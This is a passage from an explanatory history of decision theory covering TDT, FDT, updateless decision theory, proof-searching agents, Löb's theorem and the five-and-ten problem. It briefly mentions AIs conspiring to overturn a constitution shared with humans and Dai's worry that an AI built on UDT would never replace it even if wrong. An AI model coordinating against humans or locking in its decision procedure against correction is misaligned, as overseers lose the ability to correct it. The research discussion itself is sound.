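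One critic suspected that TDT assumes the answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that Omega's act changes along with the agent's. In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky returned to the calculator example. The agent has inspected its own code and Omega's, so some unobserved common cause must explain why choice and prediction still match, and the output of the computation is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument for including that output as a node, but it does not show that an agent should choose by intervening there. A two-boxer can agree that the node explains the match and still maintain that people control only their own physical actions. Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that nobody can observe a counterfactual, so theorists may define "what would have happened" in whatever way makes agents win. Anyone who rejected winning as the standard therefore had little reason to accept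 TDT.

### Solomon's problem

Philosophers call cases like the chewing-gum gene "Solomon's problem", after a story Gibbard and Harper told about the biblical king. In these cases, a simple EDT agent abstains needlessly. A theory that one-boxes because choices and predictions are correlated might seem bound to make the same mistake.

In the graph, the gene influences which goals and urges a person starts out with, and these in turn influence the decision. The gene therefore lies upstream of the output node, and the agent cuts the connection when it sets the node. Let *g* be the probability that the agent has the gene, given everything it knows about its own starting state. The chance of dying from an abscess is:

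If it chews: 0.89*g* + 0.08(1 − *g*)

If it abstains: 0.99*g* + 0.11(1 − *g*)

Chewing lowers the risk by 3 to 10 percentage points, whatever *g* is, so the agent chews. A CDT agent chews too, but if it ignores the evidence from its urge and uses the proportion of carriers in the whole population, it will misjudge its own risk.

In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction follows from the output of the agent's computation, whereas in the chewing-gum problem the gene helps to determine which computation runs. TDT relies on the agent being able to observe its own starting state, though. An agent that notices its urge for gum already knows most of what its choice could reveal about the gene, as in the tickle defence of EDT. Yudkowsky said that TDT as he had formulated it did not cover an agent unable to observe its own utility function. Humans are often in that position, though a program that can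 read its own code is less likely to be.

### Drescher's alternatives

Gary Drescher had reached similar answers in *Good and Real*. He argued that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of a goal that the act does not cause, provided the goal would be met if the agent acted that way. In one of the book's puzzles, both boxes are transparent. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the player will take only box B regardless of whether it appears full or empty, and its predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time. A player may therefore see the million while deciding whether to leave the $1,000, and Drescher thought the player should leave it.

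The difficulty was specifying which non-causal links count. A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so crossing is strong evidence that the road is clear, but it does not make the road clear. Some readers on LessWrong could not see how Drescher's relation distinguished this case from Newcomb's problem. TDT gives a definite answer because the pedestrian's decision depends on the state of the road, and not the other way around.

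In August 2009 Drescher proposed a different approach, which he called metacircular decision theory. Agents differ in which facts they hold fixed when they imagine taking different actions, and he suggested that an agent should choose these facts as well as its action. It would look for the set of facts that led to the best results when used to evaluate its actions, and repeat the process until a further round changed nothing.

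Yudkowsky objected that an agent already needs a decision theory to judge which set gives the best results, and that different starting theories may lead to different final ones. A CDT agent that begins at seven in the morning would settle on the patchwork described in the previous section, which treats predictors differently depending on when they copied its code. He therefore saw Drescher's proposal as a test for decision theories and doubted that it was itself a decision theory. Drescher agreed that his proposal was hastily specified and too simple to be correct, and called TDT more promising than any other theory he knew, including his own. He also suggested restating TDT for an agent that thinks of itself as one physical body. Such an agent asks what would be true "if-timelessly" it acted in a certain way, which includes everything downstream of its computation wherever that computation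 runs. CDT, EDT and TDT then differ in how they interpret the word "if".

### Which computations move together

In all these examples, the graph is already drawn. Drawing it is easy for exact copies and perfect simulations. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* concedes that TDT has no general method for cases in which one computation is only loosely correlated with another, or reasons about it abstractly without simulating it. Dai pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability to a single unproved mathematical statement such as P = NP, let alone measure the correlation between two different agents. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no formal theory of logical uncertainty. He had only attached a few simple logical inferences to Pearl's graphs, but he thought this was still an improvement on CDT, whose defenders took their counterfactuals as given.

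Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it meant for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if supposing a particular output for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, from February 2010, Drescher showed that this definition is too broad.

His example uses two transparent boxes, the smaller of which holds $1,000. A predictor perfectly simulates the player to find out whether they would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. It also picks an extremely distant digit of pi, tells the player which one, and computes whether it is zero. The player cannot compute the digit and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being zero. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if either the player would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. A player who would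 take only the large box therefore has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the million, compared with 10 per cent for one who would take both.

When a TDT agent sees the million, it infers that the digit of pi is not zero if it takes only the large box, and zero if it takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on the agent's choice. The million stays in the box whatever the agent does, so the agent takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. An agent that reasons this way will find the large box empty nine times in ten.

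The definition had to change because choosing boxes cannot affect a digit of pi. Yudkowsky considered mapping which mathematical facts make others true, as Pearl's graphs do for physical facts, but leaned towards treating mathematical knowledge differently when it comes from observing the world. The agent learned how its choice and the digit were related by seeing money in a box. It should therefore represent the money as a physical event with two causes, the prediction and the digit. Changing the prediction then changes the money but not the digit.

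Drescher doubted that this distinction would hold. If someone reads a result off the screen of an automatic theorem prover, it is unclear whether they have learned it by mathematics or by observation. The predictor could also tell a player whose eyes were closed the mathematical fact that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together imply that the box is full. Drescher also objected that the proposed arrows presupposed the notion of dependence they were meant to explain. Yudkowsky then suggested drawing a boundary around a computation as soon as its result physically affects anything. He admitted that this looked ad hoc, though it also solved another puzzle. Suppose Omega tells an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma that its opponent, Agent X, will make the same move, and X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The moves match only because Omega compared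 them afterward, so the agent has no reason to cooperate with the paper.

This exchange is an early statement of the problem of *logical counterfactuals*, which Schwarz later raised about functional decision theory. Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. Mathematicians informally reason in a similar way. They knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved either, and they found this far more informative than the fact that 2 = 1 implies the theorem, yet both implications are valid in classical logic. A TDT agent needs a rule for distinguishing useful suppositions from useless ones, and Yudkowsky did not have one.

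### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that Schwarz refereed, restated TDT's idea by describing a decision as the output of a mathematical function. When two physical systems compute the same function, as the calculators on Mars and Venus do, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. The three theories then differ only in that an EDT agent conditions on its act, a CDT agent intervenes on its act, and an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function.

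TDT also fits the last description, so the change was mostly in presentation, although people also use the newer name, functional decision theory, for theories closer to Dai's. Yudkowsky and Soares judged theories by how well the agents who follow them do, even in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the rational player in that case takes both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares also still had to assume a graph that already showed which systems depended on the decision function, so the difficulty Drescher had found in 2010 remained.

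### Players who respond to strategies

Omega and the desert driver respond only to the choice they expect the agent to make. Yudkowsky said that TDT worked only in problems like these, or where symmetry ensured that two players would act alike. In most negotiations, each side responds to the other's strategy, which again creates an endless chain of conditions, without the symmetry that would end it.

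One of Yudkowsky's unsolved problems, which came from Robin Hanson, involves ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, so all six members of the new majority gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who have nothing, and all six do better with a sixth each. Every majority can be outbid in this way. Hanson had suggested that AIs would therefore be unable to conspire to overturn a constitution they shared with humans. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that, and wanted a theory that would predict what such agents would do. Readers told him that game theorists already knew the problem as an "empty core" and had no good general solution either.

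Dai found a case in which a TDT agent would do better by building an agent that does not use TDT. In his comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Omega runs a Prisoner's Dilemma among its own TDT programs and one program that the agent submits. Omega's programs can read the submitted code but cannot modify themselves, and each has an even chance of facing another TDT program or the submitted one. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

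If the agent submits a CDT program, that program will defect. Omega's programs calculate that cooperating will get them 5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 2.5, while defecting will get them only 1 because everyone will defect. So they cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A TDT program would cooperate and get only 5. Even a TDT agent would therefore submit the CDT program, and if it had to play in person for high enough stakes, it would rewrite itself to defect.

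Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for a class of problems that excluded this one, because Omega's programs were responding to how the newcomer decides as well as to what it does. He also wondered what would happen if the programs refused to be exploited and defected against any CDT newcomer, even if they did worse as a result, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. Whether this threat works depends on which side settles its strategy first, and TDT doesn't specify which side that is when the players are only predicting each other. He compared the problem to a game of chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

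Vladimir Nesov's criticism applied even without a second strategic player. He noted that TDT agents, which choose an action after taking their observations into account, would do better by choosing in advance a plan that covers everything they might observe. A TDT agent free to rewrite itself would therefore move towards such a plan, for the same reason that a CDT agent would move towards TDT. Yudkowsky had already conceded the main example, Nesov's counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent. He thought that a reflectively consistent agent had to pay, but the coin toss does not depend on the agent's decision, so TDT's procedure includes no step for disregarding the result.

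## Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. Wei Dai published the theory in August 2009, with Nesov's counterfactual mugging as its first worked example. Dai had been working towards it for about a decade because of a separate puzzle about how to reason when there may be many copies of oneself.

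### Copies on the everything-list

Dai announced the everything-list in January 1998, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. If all possible universes exist, as its members supposed, then anyone reading a message on the list is probably reading it in many places at once. A popular approach, the self-sampling assumption, was to reason as if one were a random sample from all observers. Dai discussed what could be learned from this premise in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999). Using the assumption requires deciding who counts as an observer, and list members had no agreed rule for that.

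Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, suggested doing without the assumption. He imagined an unconscious oracle that answers questions to promote some goal. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave it, and it gives the answer with the best results. A person betting on a tossed coin could do the same. Indistinguishable versions of that person exist in worlds where the coin landed heads and worlds where it landed tails, so the person can consider what would happen if all of them bet. Jacques Mallah, another list member, objected that the person still has to know how much weight each kind of world carries.

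The following year, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (2002), Dai tried to show that the assumption could lead to bad choices. In his simplified version of the example, two copies of a person each choose between two options without knowing whether they are copy A or copy B. Their choices decide which prizes the original person wins:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's choice | Good television | Worse television |
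| Copy B's choice | Stereo | Good television |

The person likes the good television best and the stereo least, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, and considers only the prize it will win, picks option 2. The other copy does the same, and the person gets two televisions. Dai proposed that each copy should consider itself to be both A and B, so that its choice determines both prizes. It would then pick option 1.

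Dai retracted the argument within two weeks. Because the copies' choices interact, he now treated them as players in a game. If each expects the other to pick option 1, each does best by picking it too, and the self-sampling assumption causes no trouble. He had also found a case where his proposal seemed to fail, in which two people with opposed interests play a Prisoner's Dilemma after forgetting which of them they are. Players who consider themselves to be both people will cooperate, which Dai regarded in 2002 as the wrong answer.

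By March 2006 he had returned to the oracle's method. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described an ideal decision maker as a mathematical structure contained in larger ones. The decision maker identifies the structures that contain it, decides which of them it cares about, and deduces how each of its options would affect them. It then takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. Brent Meeker complained that this decision maker seemed to stand outside the structure it was part of. Dai answered that the decision maker only seems to stand outside because it can't deduce its own decision beforehand. If it could, someone could build an AI that predicted its own decision and then did the opposite.

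Dai later called this message an early version of UDT. The decision maker never tries to work out which of the structures it is in.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a problem in which it matters whether the agent takes that step. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails, so it has had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. It will never meet Omega again.

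The two policies have these values before the toss:

Pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Before the flip, if Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, a policy of paying has an expected value of 5,000*r* − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − *r*) dollars, so paying is better when *r* is above 50.5 per cent.

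CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. The EDT agent already knows how the coin landed, so paying would give it no good news. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined.

Both agents would commit to paying if they heard about the game before Omega examined them. If Omega has already examined them but nobody has seen the coin, the EDT agent would still commit, because its commitment is evidence of a favourable prediction. The CDT agent would not, because it can no longer influence the prediction. Both therefore lack reflective consistency in this problem.

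### The 2009 version

*Towards a New Decision Theory* considers a program that can read its own source code, S. The program receives an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output string Y. Dai treats the world as another program that runs S as a subroutine. The agent's choice of Y determines what S returns on input X wherever the world runs it. It also determines what any differently written program returns on X if that program always gives the same outputs as S.

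The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates. For each candidate there are various possible execution histories, which are complete records of what the program does. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister sets out the rule as follows:

EU(Y, given input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E ranges over the possible combinations of histories, one for each program on the list, and U(E) is the utility of a combination. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories in E if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition", meaning whatever ability it has to judge how a program will behave without being certain. He left open how this would work, since nobody had a theory of logical uncertainty.

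In Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in the tails world, where Omega asks, and $10,100 in the heads world. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Paying averages $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing, so the agent pays. When the agent receives the input "tails", it is choosing its output for that input, but it still includes the heads world in the average because Omega's prediction of that output affects what happens there.

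A UDT agent can learn from evidence even though it never rules out worlds, as Dai's second example shows. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. After one red ball, a person using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, will say 4/9. A UDT agent says the same. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the worlds where the first ball was red, so the other worlds make no difference when it compares possible answers. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of the worlds where the first was, so answering 4/9 gives the best average score. An agent can therefore update in the usual way whenever its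 choice after one observation has no effect in worlds where it would have observed something else.

UDT also handles the puzzle about the prizes. Both copies receive the same input, so the agent compares getting a television and a stereo with getting two televisions, and picks option 1 without needing a probability of being copy A.

Philosophers had long disagreed about such probabilities. Suppose a coin toss leaves one copy of a person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Every copy wakes with the same memories and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Some philosophers put the probability of tails at a half, and others at two thirds. A UDT agent that cares about the copies' average winnings will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket. One that cares about their total winnings will pay up to about 67 cents, because it wins twice if the coin landed tails. Dai concluded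 that the two camps differed in their preferences.

### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010, Dai reported a fault in this version, which became known as UDT1. In his example, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

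The copy that sees "1" asks what its twin will do if it chooses A. If choosing A implies that the twin also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the twin chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that the twin chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10, so the copy has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. But the twin reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

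Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first of the two on the list. Copy 1 then looks up its own number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B.

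McAllister gives the general rule. For every policy *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is now the probability of the histories E if the agent followed *f* throughout. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest total, and when input X arrives it returns *f*\*(X). The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so the agent could do it once, before observing anything.

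A UDT1 agent can also get stuck on an inferior plan. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent takes the $10 if it expects that it would have taken the $10 in the other case. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies and takes the $20.

Some readers doubted that UDT1 needed replacing. They pointed out that a UDT1 agent would win the numbered-copies game if its mathematical intuition assigned suitable probabilities. Others called this cheating because it hid the solution in the mathematical intuition, the one component nobody could explain.

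UDT1.1 is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. With two actions and two possible inputs, there are four policies. With two actions and a ten-bit input, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai said that his correction was straightforward only when every agent had the same code and the same preferences. Agents that store their labels differently may not agree on which policy comes first on the list. He thought that agents with different preferences might need an explicit rule for merging them to get good results.

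### Comparison with TDT

| | TDT | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | The output of its present computation | Its output on the present input | Its whole policy |
| Does it update on what it observes? | Yes | No | No |
| How it judges consequences | By cutting arrows in a causal graph | By mathematical intuition | By mathematical intuition |
| Counterfactual mugging | No clear answer | Pays | Pays |
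| Numbered copies | Dai suspected that it fails | Can fail | Succeeds |

Unlike a TDT agent, a UDT1.1 agent that expects a counterfactual mugging has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss, because it will already follow the policy it would install. It is therefore reflectively consistent in any problem where the outcome depends only on the agent's policy. TDT is reflectively consistent in fewer problems, but UDT1.1's range still excludes Dai's tournament from the previous section, in which submitting a CDT program was advantageous.

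UDT does not solve Drescher's problem of deciding which mathematical facts to hold fixed either. It leaves logical counterfactuals to the agent's mathematical intuition. Slepnev and others soon tried to replace that intuition with a search for proofs.

### Why pay after losing?

Many readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* could not see why anyone would hand over the money, since the coin had already landed and no future game depended on their answer. One defender asked them to imagine Omega announcing instead that they would have received $10,000 if they had been willing to pay on tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. This reply shows that the disposition is valuable, but a critic can agree and still call paying irrational, as with Newcomb's problem.

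Another reader tried to make paying Omega seem natural with an example. A lottery company comes to your house with the last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a friend pays $100 for one on your behalf, and it loses. Most people would feel they owed the friend $100. But unlike Omega, a friend may do you another favour someday.

Paying also conflicts with a formal argument for updating. The economist Paolo Ghirardato had listed axioms that an agent's preferences satisfy if and only if the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. In November 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai pointed out that the counterfactual mugging leads to a violation of one of these axioms. He took this as a reason to look for an alternative to updating. Someone who finds the axiom more convincing than the expected gain of $4,950 can instead take the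 conflict as a reason to refuse to pay.

The deeper disagreement is about whether to care what happens in worlds that turn out not to be real. In a later exchange, a critic told Dai that he cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act otherwise. Dai found it odd that such a person would want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world is real. The critic thought the earlier and later selves had different incentives, since committing is profitable before the facts are known but paying is not profitable afterwards.

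In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents who pay either way finish $9,900 ahead, and agents who refuse either way get nothing. This seems to favour agents who care about both worlds, but an agent who cares only about the real one can also have a reason to pay, without being updateless. If it knows that it will treat heads and tails alike, it can regard its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on the other side.

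### Which prior?

A UDT agent never replaces its prior, so it needs a good one. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this with No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent.

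A UDT agent still uses its initial probabilities after meeting Omega, so the meeting doesn't settle whether it should pay. One reader thought this was obviously wrong. Defenders answered that a world containing Omega is more probable than one containing both Omega and a hidden No-mega, and that some third being might just as easily reward payers. These judgements about the prior are reasonable, but they don't follow from UDT.

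Dai suggested including every mathematical structure, drawing on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all such structures physically exist. If they do, there is no single real world for the prior to describe. Dai let the weights on different worlds express how much the agent cares about each one. This avoids the question of which weights are correct, but the designer of an AI must still decide what the AI should care about across all of mathematics.

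It is also unclear how much of its knowledge the agent should ignore. Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and ask for the money if the digit is odd. An agent that has computed the digit may conclude that the digit is even in no possible world, and refuse to pay. UDT as Dai wrote it ignores what the agent has observed but not what it has calculated. To make the agent pay, a designer would have to make it ignore some of its mathematical knowledge as well.

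### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) listed seven major problems that he believed nobody had definitively solved, and he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. Several of the problems were old, such as how to define logical counterfactuals and what to make of the CDT agent who does better in a population of TDT or UDT agents. He has since added that a lone UDT agent gains no such advantage among CDT agents. He also noted that humans cannot read their own source code, so it is unclear how they could use UDT.

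Another problem is that UDT cannot represent selfish preferences. Its utility function scores complete histories of worlds, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". Suppose a selfish person expects to be copied tonight. Today she wants both copies to do well, since she could wake up as either. Tomorrow each copy will want any money for itself, so today she would like to bind them to share it. UDT avoids this conflict by leaving out the selfish preference that causes it. An engineer can build an AI without such preferences, and some people argue that a rational person would agree beforehand to care about all her copies. But humans do seem to have these preferences, and Dai did not know what they should do under UDT.

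He was also unsure how an agent could ignore its own calculations without creating new problems. When two agents can predict each other, each may gain by committing before it works out what the other will do. Both then have an incentive to commit while they know very little, and they may commit themselves to a conflict that neither wants.

Dai had at first suggested that MIRI was wrong to present functional decision theory, which he regarded as a variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He soon withdrew the complaint because he had reviewed drafts of the paper without objecting. He said that UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once in the early days, when nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long. He still thought it better than any other specific theory he knew, but he strongly opposed building it into an AI, because if UDT is reflectively consistent, an AI that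 starts with it will never choose to replace it, even if it is wrong.

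## The decision theory mailing list and agents that search for proofs

By April 2010, Dai, Drescher, Nesov, Slepnev and others were discussing decision theory on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. The Singularity Institute was interested in the same questions, and in early 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its visiting fellows had been working on formalising updateless decision theory.

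Ideas from the list reached LessWrong slowly. Slepnev, a programmer, emailed the list a design for an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. He copied the email into a LessWrong comment and, when two readers asked for more, expanded it into a post in August 2010. Other results took between eight months and two years to appear, and readers who suggested a solution in the comments sometimes learned that the list had already discussed it. Members worried about taking credit for each other's work. Slepnev opened his post by saying that his design built on an idea of Nesov's, which built on Dai's theory, which built on Yudkowsky's, and that he hoped not to offend anyone. When he became an unpaid research associate of the institute in December 2011, he told readers that it had not sworn him to secrecy.

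### Proving what an action would achieve

Dai's theory relied on a "mathematical intuition" that nobody could specify. Slepnev's post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced it with a search for proofs. As in Dai's theory, the agent is a program running inside a larger program, the world. Here the agent can read the source code of both, nothing is random, and the world's single output is the utility achieved. The agent chooses as follows:

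1. Search all proofs up to some fixed length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the utility is *u*".
2. Find the theorem with the largest *u*.
3. Output the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to decide whether to fill box B and again to work out the payment. The agent can prove from the world program's code that taking only box B yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only box B.

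The agent does not need to be told where it appears in the world. If the predictor runs a program that is written differently from the agent's but always gives the same output, a long enough search will find a proof that the two match. Nesov discussed this in *Controlling Constant Programs* in September 2010. The world program takes no input, so its output is a fixed number, yet the agent's choice helps determine that number.

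This design raises an obvious worry. The agent will take only one action, so any statement about what happens if it takes the other has a false premise and is therefore true in ordinary logic. For example, if an agent takes only box B, the statement "if it takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars" is true.

Slepnev argued that the agent would never prove two different payoffs for the same action if its axioms were sound, meaning that they proved only truths. Suppose it did so for taking both boxes. The two payoffs would together imply that it does not take both, and from this it could prove that taking both pays any sum at all. It would then take both boxes because that action had the highest proven payoff, so its axioms would have proved something false. The argument holds only if the limit on proof length leaves room for these extra steps.

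A commenter showed why the agent has to rely on what it can prove, not merely on what is true. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes the first statement true, because an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. Both of the adviser's statements are true, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have gotten from action 1.

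### Löb's theorem

Whether an agent can be misled by valid proofs depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and to stronger theories. Programs and proofs can be written as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. Let □P stand for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

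If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove this statement only when it can already prove P. When P is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to saying that PA never proves 0 = 1. A consistent PA cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove this statement either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

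The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If PA proves L, then P." Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. It also uses the fact that PA can check proofs, so whenever PA proves something, it also proves that it has done so, and PA knows this about itself. The argument then runs:

1. Assume that PA proves □P → P.
2. PA reasons about what would follow if it proved L. It would then have proved □L → P, because that is what L says. It would also have proved □L, by checking its proof of L. Combining the two gives a proof of P. So PA proves □L → □P.
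3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves □L → P.
4. This is what L says, so PA has proved L.
5. PA can check that proof, so it proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, PA proves P.

Löb's theorem lets certain programs cooperate after reading each other's code, and it makes it hard for a program to trust a successor that reasons the same way. The theorem also matters for a single agent that acts on proofs, because such an agent can make a statement true by finding a proof of it.

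### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and nobody is predicting anything. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, showed how a proof-searching agent could end up with the $5. His agent differs from Slepnev's original in one respect. It records the first payoff it proves for each action, and doesn't look for others. Suppose it also knows that if "taking the $10 yields nothing" has a proof, it will find that proof before any other about the $10. PA can then reason as follows:

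1. The world's code shows that taking the $5 yields $5, and the agent finds the proof.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that it does not take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing, because the "if" is false.
4. The agent finds this proof first, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.
5. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5.
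6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. If PA is sound, it does.

The claim that the $10 is worthless is true only because the agent acts on it. Benson-Tilsen calls such claims "spurious counterfactuals". The argument requires the agent to know its search order. If steps 1 and 4 worked for any order, PA could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and would be inconsistent.

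Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at MIRI, was the first to notice that spurious proofs were a problem for these agents. In March 2012 Slepnev gave an example, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, in which a separate program supplies the agent with a proof. If the agent finds the proof valid, it takes the action that the proof shows to be best. The program searches only for a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and that not taking it yields at most $5. If this statement has a proof, the program will find it and the agent will take the $5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5 even though it is the wrong amount.

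A designer could cause the same failure by accident. If the world has to do a long calculation before it pays out the $10, a genuine proof that the $10 is better has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof may be much shorter because it can skip the calculation. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first.

### Playing chicken with the universe

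Nesov found a fix in April 2011. Before comparing any payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. This became known as "playing chicken with the universe".

Slepnev published the rule that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It can also tell whether a statement has a proof, since one can write a program that stops only when it finds one. The agent uses the oracle with a formal system such as PA:

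1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the world's code that taking the $10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The first rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it proves only the correct payoff for each action, and the agent takes the $10. The first rule never takes effect, because its presence in the code stops PA from proving what the agent will do.

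The oracle also removed the limit on proof length, which was arbitrary and could not be derived from the world's code. With the oracle, Slepnev could define precisely how a choice could be optimal in a deterministic world. If PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action that PA proves to be best.

But PA may not prove a payoff for every action, and Slepnev's instructions for that case were to "break down and cry". He expected this to happen often in games between players with different code or payoffs. One reader suggested treating an action with no provable payoff as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then function but would not call it optimal. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* pointed out that the agent must be able to tell which of two utilities is larger, and argued that this fails when utilities can be any real number.

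*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) described a version that doesn't need a halting oracle, which no computer can contain. Suppose the genuine proofs of the payoffs have at most *L* steps. If the agent also found a proof of a spurious payoff for an action within *L* steps, it could combine the two proofs into one, slightly longer than 2*L*, that it does not take that action. The agent can therefore rule out such spurious proofs by applying the chicken rule to proofs up to this combined length before comparing payoffs. But the designer has to know *L* in advance. A commenter added that the length of the search is part of the agent's own code, so increasing it might also lengthen the proofs about the agent.

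Benson-Tilsen asked whether a less peculiar rule could replace the chicken rule. He studied agents that have an oracle and know the order in which they look for payoffs, and showed that only one kind of order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first look for a proof that the action leads to the best imaginable outcome. If PA had ruled out an action, that action would then appear to lead to the best outcome, so the agent would take a ruled-out action, as it would under the chicken rule.

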